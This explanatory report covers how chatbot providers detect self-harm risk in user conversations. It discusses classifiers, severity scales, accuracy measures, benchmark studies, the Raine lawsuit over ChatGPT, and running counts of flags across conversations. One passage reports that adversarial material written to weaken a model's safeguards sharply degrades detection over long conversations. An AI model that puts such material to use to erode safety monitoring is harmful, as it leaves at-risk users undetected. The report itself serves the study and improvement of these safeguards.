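# Monitoring chatbot conversations over time for self-harm risk: accuracy, false alarms and privacy

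## What is being looked for, and in how much of the record

Chatbot companies monitor for self-harm by automatically searching users' conversations for signs that someone may be thinking of suicide or of hurting themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both do this. Responses to a flagged conversation range from showing a helpline number on the screen to messaging a relative. Some people injure themselves with no wish to die, but *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, covers suicide and self-harm together because they often occur in the same people and AI systems have trouble telling the two intentions apart.

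A company can check each message for signs of self-harm risk as it arrives, or it can keep some record of a user and look for risk that builds up over weeks. Keeping a record may catch people whom message-by-message checks miss, but it also means holding sensitive information about a great many people who were never in danger. Whether that is worth it depends on what the company is looking for and how much of a user's history it needs to find it.

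### Two users with the same record

A hypothetical user, Maya, asks a chatbot on Monday how to find a new home for an old dog. On Thursday she asks about sleeping badly since she lost her job. The following week she wants help with a letter thanking her sister for everything and apologising for old quarrels. Many people ask each of these things every day, but together they could come from someone putting her affairs in order before ending her life.

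Daniel is a novelist whose main character is a woman preparing to die. He works on the dog in one session, the sleepless nights in another and the letter in a third. He drafts in her voice and doesn't always say that it is fiction, so his record can match Maya's almost exactly. Keeping more of the record helps with Maya, but it helps with Daniel only if the novel is mentioned somewhere in it.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes conversations that look benign alone but worrying together. It introduces safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes that carry earlier warning signs into a later chat. The classifier in Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* deliberately flags fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts.

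### The message, the conversation and the user

A message-level classifier is a program that scores a single message for signs of self-harm risk without using earlier messages. A conversation-level monitor judges a whole conversation, or the conversation so far, so a request for help with a letter can count for more after an hour of despairing messages. Cross-conversation monitoring covers the largest unit, the user, by keeping information from earlier conversations and using it in later ones. In its strongest form, it produces a user-level risk score, a number estimated from a person's history and meant to express their risk. Saltz and Leibowicz divide monitoring beyond a single conversation into links between sessions, the account as a whole, and signals from outside the chatbot.

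An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what unit it refers to, such as a message or a user. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless messages, and a user who is well sends 200 messages a week. If the errors are independent, that user has an 18% chance of at least one false flag in any given week. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on people like Daniel, so fewer users would be falsely flagged, but those users would be flagged repeatedly.

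### What happens to a message

Suppose Maya now writes something more direct. Companies publish only outlines of their procedures, and the details differ, but the steps come in roughly the same order.

Automated tools check the message first. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes an internal version of the company's moderation tool that covers prompts, replies and uploaded files. Such a classifier usually produces a score, and its makers choose the threshold above which content is flagged. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some content it should have blocked had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said that it was adjusting the thresholds.

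Next, the chatbot changes its reply. OpenAI trains its models to refuse instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and point to a helpline. Some of this needs no separate classifier, because the chatbot's own model recognises the risk. In Claude, a separate detection system may also trigger a banner with helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company would rather show a banner that nobody needs than miss a person who could use one.

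Only some flags are passed on to a person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which an adult can name one contact in advance. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that looks serious, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief notice with no details of the chat. Parents of linked teenage accounts can also receive alerts, although Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) covers a report that this had not worked. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who cannot keep up with the material.

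A mention of suicide is enough reason to show a banner, but before alerting a family member, a reviewer needs to know whether the person is in danger now. A program that is good at detecting the topic may be poor at judging immediate danger.

### Four targets

A claim that a system "identifies suicidal users" could refer to any of four targets.

- Expressed ideation: has the person put suicidal thoughts into words, openly or indirectly? Suicidal ideation runs from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with a plan.
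- Present severity: how serious are those thoughts at the moment?
- A later attempt: will the person try to end their life within some stated period?
- Death by suicide within some stated period.

Detection means recognizing risk that a person has expressed, and it covers both finding ideation and grading its severity. Future attempts and deaths have to be predicted, by estimating whether the person will later harm themselves.

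For severity, clinicians have a widely used yardstick in the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which researchers at three American universities developed for a 2007 study of depressed adolescents. It grades suicidal ideation in five levels:

1. A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up.
2. Thoughts of killing oneself, without a method, an intention or a plan.
3. Thoughts that include at least one possible method, but no worked-out plan and no intention of acting.
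4. Some intention of acting, but no specific plan.
5. A plan that the person has worked out at least in part, with some intention of carrying it out.

The full form, which appears in County of Monterey's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent*, has the interviewer record the past month separately from the worst time in the person's life. The interviewer also rates how often the thoughts come, how long they last and how well the person can control them. A separate part covers behaviour, with individual entries for actual attempts, attempts someone else interrupted, attempts the person broke off, and preparations. An act done with any wish to die counts as an attempt, even if it causes no injury. Self-injury with no such wish has its own entry.

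A shorter screening version sorts the answers into three risk bands: low for levels 1 and 2, moderate for level 3, and high for levels 4 and 5 or recent suicidal behaviour. These bands are conventions that users of the scale can change, and the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* encourages each organisation to set its own thresholds for action. Researchers also don't always agree on what counts as a positive screen. The review *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* found one study that left out passive ideation, which the others usually counted.

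The scale is hard to apply to chatbot conversations because it depends on somebody asking its questions. Maya's three conversations contain no answers to them, so a program's level 4 rating is a guess about what she would have said.

Severity is only loosely related to what happens later, even when a trained interviewer has asked about it. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022) used the national death register to follow 18,684 consecutive patients at Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department, where staff used the short screen. Thirteen died by suicide within a week and 107 within a year. A score of level 3 or above identified 56.5% of those who died within a week, but only 41.4% of those who died within a year. Of the 3,776 patients who scored 3 or above, 37 (about 1%) died by suicide within a year.

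About a fifth of the patients had an incomplete rating, so these percentages depend partly on statistical estimates of the missing scores. Staff also admitted about half of the people at level 3 or above to hospital straight away. If that saved some lives, the scale will look like a worse predictor than it was.

### Where the right answers would come from

Judging whether a system is right or wrong requires ground truth, meaning an independent record of the correct answer, and each target requires a different record.

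Detection of expressed ideation is checked against the judgement of trained people reading the same text. This is the one target that can be more or less settled from the chat log alone, because the log contains everything that was expressed. Readers will still disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on a related question, whether the chatbot's replies were desirable.

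Severity has to be checked against a recent interview because, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, people can move towards a crisis and back again, sometimes within a single conversation. Confirming an attempt requires follow-up with the person or medical records, though the records will miss many attempts that caused no injury. Confirming a death requires a register and a real name to look up in it. Even register data can require judgement. The official cause of 26 of the 107 Stockholm deaths was an event of undetermined intent, and Bjureberg and colleagues counted these as suicides so as not to underestimate the total.

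A chatbot provider seldom has any of this beyond the text. When a user stops writing, the log looks the same whether the person recovered, moved to a competitor or died. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning models have had some success at finding suicide risk in fixed collections such as social media posts and clinical notes. In a live chat, the program has to work from an unfinished conversation, with signals scattered over messages and sometimes over weeks. The team, who work at the helpline service Crisis Text Line, found almost no studies of live detection in consumer chatbots, and none that followed young users to see what happened to them.

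Chat logs sometimes contain information found in no other record. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. She later died. Her chat log was better evidence of expressed suicidal ideation than her medical file could have been.

### Cases that pull the targets apart

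Suppose a woman calmly tells a chatbot that she tried to end her life nine years ago and is glad she survived. The Columbia form would record a lifetime attempt, no recent suicidal behaviour and no present ideation. Flagging her would be a mistake if the system is meant to detect present ideation, but her history is highly relevant if it is meant to predict a later attempt, because past suicidal behaviour is among the strongest predictors.

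A volunteer on a crisis line uses a chatbot to rehearse difficult calls. His messages are full of explicit suicidal statements, none of them about himself. A message-level classifier will flag many of them. A conversation-level monitor has a decent chance of detecting that he is practicing. But a system that only counts warnings across conversations would rank him among the highest-risk users on the service, and a longer record would make this error worse.

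Most readers would not flag a student's message that one more group project will be the death of him. But some people joke about dying to see how others react before they disclose suicidal thoughts, so the correct label depends on the rule the labellers follow. Asking the student what he meant would probably settle the question faster than searching a month of his chat history.

A man in real danger might ask a chatbot only for recipes. A flawless detector of expressed ideation would not flag him, because he has expressed none. If the aim is to predict a later attempt or death, that is a miss, and judging his whole history instead of a single message would not help, because the evidence is not in the record.

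### Measuring accuracy

In an invented example, trained readers read 1,000 conversations and find that 100 express suicidal ideation. A program flags 170 of the same 1,000.

| | Ideation expressed | Not expressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the program flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flags that are true cases (80 of 170, or 47%). The other 90 flags are false alarms. Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on the stated target. The flag on Daniel's novel would be among the 90 here, but it would be correct under Anthropic's policy of also flagging fiction about suicide.

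The positive likelihood ratio (LR+) is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, here 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. A flag multiplies the odds of a true case by 8. The odds before any flag were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. After a flag they are 8 to 9, which is the same 47%. The base rate, the share of the population with the condition, is one in ten in this example. That is high, and PPV drops steeply when cases are rarer.

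Unlike these measures, AUROC does not depend on where the threshold is set. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In the Stockholm study, the severity scale had an AUROC of 0.72 for suicide within a week and 0.62 for suicide within a year. The confidence interval for the one-week figure was wide (0.58 to 0.86) because there were so few deaths.

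### How common the signs are

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI in October 2025. About 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without plans or intent, so dividing one percentage by the other would not give, for example, the number of such messages per user at risk.

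ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so OpenAI's rate meant roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, from before May 2026, put weekly users above 900 million, and its DevDay 2026 Recap gave a total of 1.2 billion in September 2026. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer rate for users as a whole. If the old rate still held, it would now mean about 1.8 million people a week.

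OpenAI's figures are uncertain. The company called them an initial analysis and warned that, because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. The announcement also gave no earlier figures for comparison, which *Moral hazard*, an opinion piece in DT Next, criticised. The 0.15% comes from a detection system that, by OpenAI's own account, has to allow some false positives to find enough of the real cases. The company gave no error rate for it. If the system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those false alarms alone would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%.

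## Judging risk from one message or one conversation

OpenAI gave no error rate for the system behind its weekly figures, so evidence on accuracy has to come from elsewhere, including outside tests of a moderation tool the company offers to other developers. This evidence covers only detection, because none of the tests followed the writers to see what happened to them.

### From text to a flag

A moderation classifier is a language model trained to produce scores instead of sentences. People first label many messages by whether they belong to a category, such as self-harm. Training then adjusts the model until messages in the category tend to score near 1 and the rest near 0. To judge a new message, the model converts the words into a long list of numbers that represents their meaning, then reduces that list to one score per category. OpenAI's public tool, omni-moderation, gives three separate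 scores for self-harm, covering the topic in general, stated intent and requests for instructions.

A score reflects how closely the text resembles what the labellers put in the category, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the writer has an 80% chance of being suicidal. At a flagging threshold of 0.7, a message that scores 0.71 sets off whatever response the company has chosen, but one that scores 0.69 doesn't. If Maya and Daniel send the same letter, a message-level classifier gives both the same score.

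A general-purpose language model can judge risk without special training. The operator writes a prompt that defines the categories, adds the text and asks for an answer in a fixed form, such as a single letter. The prompt can include the criteria a clinician would use. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) used a psychiatrist's criteria, which separated passive from active suicidal thoughts, covered plans and timing, and distinguished people writing about themselves from people worried about someone else.

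A prompt can also break the judgement into smaller questions. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, applied a 16-item nursing scale to transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis text service for young people. For each item, such as hopelessness or a recent loss, their program retrieved the five most relevant passages and asked a model 30 times whether the risk factor was present. It took the majority answer for each item and added up the items, counting five of them triple. A clinician can check this total item by item, which isn't possible with a single risk score such as 0.8.

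Prompted models have thresholds too, although there may be no number to adjust. The operator can tell the model in the prompt to choose the higher level when in doubt, as Krishnan and colleagues did in one version. The operator can also ask the model the same question several times and decide how many yes answers trigger a flag.

A model's judgment can change with the form of the question. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a test in which a Llama model judged whether chatbot replies met safety rules that clinicians had helped to set. Sixty-five of the replies contained a crisis resource such as a helpline, but the model marked 55 of them as still needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only to report what the replies contained, it found a resource in 54 of those 55.

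A classifier's measured accuracy also depends heavily on the test messages. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran omni-moderation on two sets of messages that clinicians had labelled. In the first set of 1,800, half the messages described a crisis and half were routine health questions on topics such as appointments and insurance. Sensitivity was 41.9% and specificity 99.9%. On the second set, 794 messages from a collection on suicide and self-harm, sensitivity was 88.2% and specificity 89.9%.

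The positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of the same tool therefore fell from about 377 to about 9. The higher figure is based on a single false alarm among 900 harmless messages, which were easy to tell from a crisis. Sensitivity was low on the first set partly because the crises included neglect and psychosis, which a general moderation tool isn't designed to find.

Most of this team work for Verily, a health technology company, and they compared omni-moderation with Verily's own filter. On the first set, which Verily had created, that filter caught 99.0% of crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. On the second set it caught 98.2% of crises but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the other messages. All the messages were standalone, and none came from a real chatbot user.

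### Grading severity

Krishnan and colleagues tested how well programs can grade severity on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist and co-author, sorted the posts into four levels based on the Columbia scale:

- Indicator: the post mentions suicide, but shows no clear sign that the writer is at risk.
- Ideation: passive suicidal thoughts or marked distress.
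- Behavior: active suicidal thoughts with signs of planning or urgency.
- Attempt: a past attempt, or signs of immediate danger.

Even this scale mixes a person's history with their present state, because a woman who calmly mentions a suicide attempt from nine years ago could be rated at the top level.

The team's main measure was F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number: 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). The hypothetical program in the previous section, with 47% precision and 80% sensitivity, would have an F1 of 0.59. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four levels, so ignoring a rare level lowers a program's score.

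| Method | Exact level correct | Macro F1, four levels | F1, high against low |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation scores, weighted | 49% | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinical prompt | 59% | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Claude Fable 5, clinical prompt | 52% | 0.520 | 0.773 |
| Calling every post "Attempt" | 41% | 0.146 | 0.787 |

The last row comes from the number of posts at each level, not from the benchmark's results. The moderation tool's best score was an F1 of 0.860, for separating the two upper levels from the two lower ones. But 65% of the posts belonged to the upper levels, so a program that put every post there would have scored 0.787.

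The moderation scores did poorly at sorting posts into the four levels, mostly because they put too many in the most severe level, including 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts. Krishnan and colleagues chose the cut-offs that turned OpenAI's scores into levels, and better cut-offs might have helped somewhat. However, scores for neighbouring levels overlapped too much for any cut-offs to separate them cleanly. OpenAI also built the tool to flag content, not to grade risk.

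The best performer was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with the clinical prompt. It still chose the wrong level for about four posts in ten, though usually by only one level. Asking it to reason before answering lowered its macro F1 to 0.435 on these long posts but helped on short statements. Every method had the most trouble with Ideation, the level for passive thoughts. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found something similar in four studies of older models, which roughly matched clinicians when risk was very low or very high but failed in between.

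It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the clinical wording. Kim wrote the definitions and the prompt and also labelled all the posts, so a model that follows the prompt will tend to agree with the labels. Two other psychiatrists labelled 20 of the posts and never differed from Kim by more than one level, but Kim alone labelled the other 496. The team also didn't test a prompt without the definitions, which would have shown whether the criteria helped or whether general-purpose models are better at this than moderation tools.

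The benchmark can't show how precise any of these programs would be in use, because precision depends on the mix of messages. The team picked all the posts by hand from a forum about suicide, looking for extra examples of levels that were scarce. The posts include no recipes, homework questions or jokes that a group project will be the death of someone. Messages like these make up nearly all the traffic on a general chatbot, so even a low error rate on them could produce most of the false alarms.

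The moderation tool's F1 for separating high from low risk was 0.86 on the first set of texts but only 0.40 to 0.43 on a second set, 405 single sentences written by clinicians. The score dropped because the tool rated too many of the milder statements as severe.

### The price of missing fewer cases

Lowering the threshold for flagging risk catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. In one study, five clinicians labelled 200 segments of real conversations from a mental-health chatbot. A single language model, without retraining, then judged the same segments under five prompts, each telling it to flag more readily than the last. It missed 87% of the cases under the least sensitive prompt and none under the most sensitive, but its false-alarm rate rose as its miss rate fell.

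A claim that a monitor catches every case therefore means little without its false-alarm rate, since a program that flags everything also catches every case. The sample also makes the model look better in one respect, because it contains a much higher proportion of cases than ordinary chat. At least 87 of the 200 segments must have been cases, since one of the more sensitive prompts caught 98.9% of cases, a percentage that a smaller number of cases could not produce.

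The model's errors were largely on segments where the clinicians had disagreed. For those segments, moving the threshold mostly changes which clinicians' labels the program matches. Labels for single turns may be even less reliable. *DistressBench* (2026), a collection of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, reports that clinical safety labels for individual turns were unreliable. If so, this limits how precisely a message-level classifier can be tuned.

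Clinicians may knowingly accept more false alarms. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* compared its Llama judge with a second system, in which a model extracts facts from a conversation and fixed rules then decide the outcome. When the facts are uncertain, the second system defaults to the worst case. On the one check that had reference answers, its rate of false crisis alarms was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for the judge. After a revision, the system blocked 16% of borderline prompts, up from 6%, partly because of the worst-case rule. The researchers told the clinicians about the rule's drawbacks, and the clinicians agreed to keep it.

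### As the conversation grows

The rest of a conversation can make a message more or less worrying than it looks alone. In one example from *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a user talks about dying, but a friend's reply makes clear that the user has just lost a game. In another, a user's remark about leaving looks harmless, but the surrounding messages show a lasting feeling that life is meaningless.

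Their benchmark contains 13,312 segments of group chat from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. In 37.6% of the high-risk segments, the only signals were indirect, such as slang or metaphors. To measure how much context helps, the team gave models either the whole segment or only the suspicious message. Context raised GPT-5's macro F1 from 0.69 to 0.72 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.73 to 0.76. The largest gain among the strongest models was about six points. Three models did better without context, one of them by about five points.

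These gains are modest, although Wang and colleagues call context essential. The test may understate the gains, since each segment covered roughly an hour at most. The team also dropped 36% of the discussions it gave its labelling models because the models' labels didn't agree, and context may matter most in those discussions. Early detection proved difficult when the team gave models only part of a segment, and a live monitor always has only part of the conversation.

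A chatbot can also fail to use earlier messages even when it has them all. For *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve fictional conversations with five user messages each. Eight progressed from vague distress to acute danger. The team tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, on these eight and recorded whether each chatbot recommended suitable real-world help in time.

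When each message arrived alone in a new chat, the chatbots managed this in 10 of 24 cases (41.7%). They did so in 21 of 24 (87.5%) when each new chat contained all the user's messages so far, with an instruction to consider them together. When the same messages arrived one at a time in an ordinary running conversation, they did so in only 12 of 24 (50.0%).

By the last message, the chatbot in the running conversation had received everything the user had written in the gathered version. But the gathered version placed the messages side by side, left out the chatbot's own replies, started afresh each time and told the model to put the evidence together. Liu and colleagues can't tell which of these differences helped. They also tested only eight stories, and the gap between the two versions was largest for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT.

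Still, the result suggests that a company could improve risk detection at little cost by running a separate monitor that collects the user's messages from a conversation and gives them to a fresh copy of a model with clear instructions. The experiment tested a chatbot's own replies rather than a monitor of this kind.

Long conversations can also make a clear statement of suicidal ideation harder to detect. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested this in a preregistered study, meaning they had committed to a plan in advance. They inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, up to 200 speaker turns into five psychotherapy transcripts and three artificial ones. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then had to identify the suicidal ideation.

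Accuracy fell in every family of models as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better overall but still declined. The clinicians didn't decline, with an average F1 of 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns, although eight clinicians are a small group for comparison.

The team tested twelve of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns and found that the drop in accuracy depended on what the earlier turns contained, not on length alone. The drop was largest after adversarial material, which is text written to weaken a model's safeguards. Repeating the instructions restored a median of 89% of the lost accuracy in therapy conversations, but only 38% after adversarial ones. A monitor that receives its instructions with every check should therefore lose less accuracy than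 one that received them hundreds of turns ago.

The inserted statements could be judged without the surrounding transcript, so this experiment measured how much that transcript distracted the model. It didn't test whether a model can combine several faint signs, as a reader of Maya's messages would have to. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that, using a set of clinician-annotated dialogues called CRADLE-Dialogue. It reports that current models do significantly worse on dialogues than on static texts and struggle to follow risk that emerges as the conversation develops.

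Few tests of this kind use long conversations. *DistressBench* has 419 conversations with more than one user message, and 416 of those have exactly three.

### Written examples and real use

Conversation-level monitors have had their best results on conversations written by clinicians. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes ASTRA, a monitor that gives a whole conversation to a GPT-5 model and asks it about eight kinds of risky behaviour. Three clinicians wrote 100 made-up therapy-style transcripts of about 15 to 60 turns and were told to make half of the risk behaviours subtle. ASTRA found every transcript in which the user expressed thoughts of self-harm and raised no false alarms on the others.

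Only about 21 of the transcripts contained such thoughts, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. The true specificity could be as low as 95%, which would mean a false alarm in one of every 20 harmless conversations. ASTRA was worse at catching the chatbot's failures, finding 74% of the transcripts in which the invented AI therapist encouraged thoughts of self-harm or responded badly to them.

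Real conversations leave more room for doubt. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations from Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, and all the conversations came from users who had agreed to share data for research.

The chatbot Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot itself is meant to recognise danger and offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans the user's text. The classifier first uses a fast model that errs towards flagging, then a slower language model that checks those flags. To find cases the classifier had missed, the team used another language model, the judge, to assess each conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not.

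For the 10,000 conversations from September 2025, the team sent clinicians any conversation flagged in at least one of four readings. Clinicians received 276 conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45 (16%). For the 10,000 conversations from December, the team required at least three flags, mainly because clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms. Clinicians then received 68 conversations, of which 35 (51%) were real cases.

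Altogether, the clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway, which is good evidence for having two layers. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. Clinicians in this part of the audit didn't check the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier had flagged. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier would have caught at most 85% of the cases this process found.

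Because the judge might have missed cases, the team also had clinicians review a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the programs' results. The clinicians found six real cases. Under the stricter December rule, the judge had flagged all six, as well as five conversations that were not real cases. Its specificity was therefore 99.2%, but its positive predictive value was only 55% (6 of 11). The conversations came from a mental-health support app, where 1% contained real signs. With only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

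For a company running a chatbot, these results are more relevant than ASTRA's perfect score, despite the developer's involvement. They come from what users actually typed, and the random sample can reveal the judge's mistakes. But they don't transfer directly to a general chatbot, where a much smaller share of conversations is about mental health.

### Beyond a single conversation

One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things such as suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how strong the urge was. The user later wrote only in this code. The classifier missed those messages because they didn't openly mention self-harm, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A monitor that assesses each conversation separately will miss such a code if the user explained it in an earlier conversation.

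The same limit affects what counts as a failure. In one of the three cases without crisis resources, the user had received them seven days earlier and received them again three days later. The audit rightly counted the conversation in between as a miss because it assessed each conversation separately. Someone reviewing all the user's conversations from that fortnight might have judged it less harshly.

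Some warning signs may never appear as alarming text. The viewpoint article *It is the journey not the destination* argues that a person can get worse over days or weeks of chatbot use without any openly unsafe output. The signs it describes include compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people. A single conversation might contain a complaint about a bad night, but it can't show that the user has been up until four every night this month or has stopped mentioning friends.

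Even a perfect conversation-level monitor would miss Maya's three requests for the same reason. Checking each conversation separately can also cause false alarms. If Daniel mentions his novel on Monday and drafts the farewell letter on Thursday, a monitor that checks only Thursday's conversation cannot identify the letter as fiction.

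## Carrying notes and warning counts from one conversation to the next

A monitor that had kept Monday's mention of the novel could have identified Thursday's letter as fiction. A company might carry information from one conversation to the next by keeping a running count of warnings or a written note about the user. It could also track its own chatbot's behaviour, which requires no judgement about the user.

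### Memory for convenience and memory for safety

ChatGPT already carries information from one conversation to the next for users' convenience. If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian, a recipe in June may leave out the meat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that she can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, delete it or turn the feature off.

In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT can use limited context from earlier conversations for safety purposes. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, this may happen even in a temporary chat with personalisation switched off, although temporary chats stay out of the user's history. OpenAI explains how to correct an ordinary memory, but describes no way for users to read or correct the safety context.

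Both kinds of memory inform the chatbot's next reply. A user-level risk score is different because it attaches a number to the person. Staff can rank users by it, and it can trigger an alert even when the user isn't chatting. Estimating such a score from someone's whole history is a prediction problem with its own evidence. But a running count of flags becomes a risk score as soon as the company sets a level at which it will act.

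### Counting flags

Counting flags takes the least extra work of any design, because the message-level classifier already produces them. The system adds one to the user's tally whenever a message scores above the threshold, gives older flags less weight, and responds when the tally gets high enough.

The most detailed public figures on one user's flags come from a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, and their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

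A system that acted only on scores above 90% would have ignored 354 of the 377 flags. The Raines also allege that the last image their son uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. A running count of flags would already have been high by then. According to the Raines, ChatGPT's ordinary memory had recorded his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline", but the chatbot was programmed to assume innocent intent in each new interaction.

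OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI's lawyers added that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of finding fault with everyone else, including Adam. OpenAI also objected, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

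The flag counts are the family's figures, not a court's findings. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still pursuing claims against the company in San Francisco in December 2026. OpenAI's reported reply is about the cause of the death and doesn't address the counts. The two sides' numbers are fairly consistent. If both are right, OpenAI's software detected signs of danger many times, and a running count might have been a reason to treat the hundredth sign differently from the first.

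### How a running count behaves

A simple rule for such a count is to keep 80% of last week's total and add the new flags:

S(t) = 0.8 × S(t−1) + this week's flags

Here S(t) is the count in week t. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and no company is known to use this exact rule. At 0.8, a flag loses half its weight in about three weeks. If the number of new flags stays the same every week, the count levels off at five times that number, because the fifth it loses each week then equals the flags it gains. At 2.5 flags a week, roughly the rate alleged for December 2024, it levels off at 12.5. At 20 a week, it levels off at 100.

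It takes a while to get there. Suppose a user has been at 2.5 flags a week for months and then jumps to 20:

| Weeks since the jump | Flags that week | Running count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 64.2 |
| 8 | 20 | 85.3 |

An alarm set at 50 would go off in the third week. Someone whose crisis lasted one week would reach 30 and then drop back without setting off the alarm. Keeping less of the old total makes the count change faster relative to its usual level, but a slow build-up also fades from the count sooner. With 0.95 in place of 0.8, a flag would take more than 13 weeks to lose half its weight, and a bad month in spring would still affect the count in autumn.

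Daniel's flags can produce the same table. While he writes the early chapters of his book, his narrator says something dark enough to be flagged two or three times a week. When he reaches the last part, he works on it every evening and gets 20 flags a week. His count passes 50 in the third week too. His numbers are identical to those of someone whose suicidal thoughts are getting worse, so tuning the decay rate or the alarm level won't tell the two apart.

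When Daniel finishes the book, his flags stop. If his count had reached 100, it would take ten weeks to fall below 12.5. The count of a person who had decided to harm themselves and stopped talking about it would fall the same way. *It is the journey not the destination* points out that the highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least. A falling count is therefore weak evidence that someone is recovering.

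Heavy use can also raise the count even if what a person says doesn't change. Suppose, as before, that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. The count would settle at about 1 for a user who sends 200 messages a week, and at 10.5 for someone equally well who sends 300 messages a day. The higher count is close to the 12.5 that corresponds to Adam Raine's alleged rate in December.

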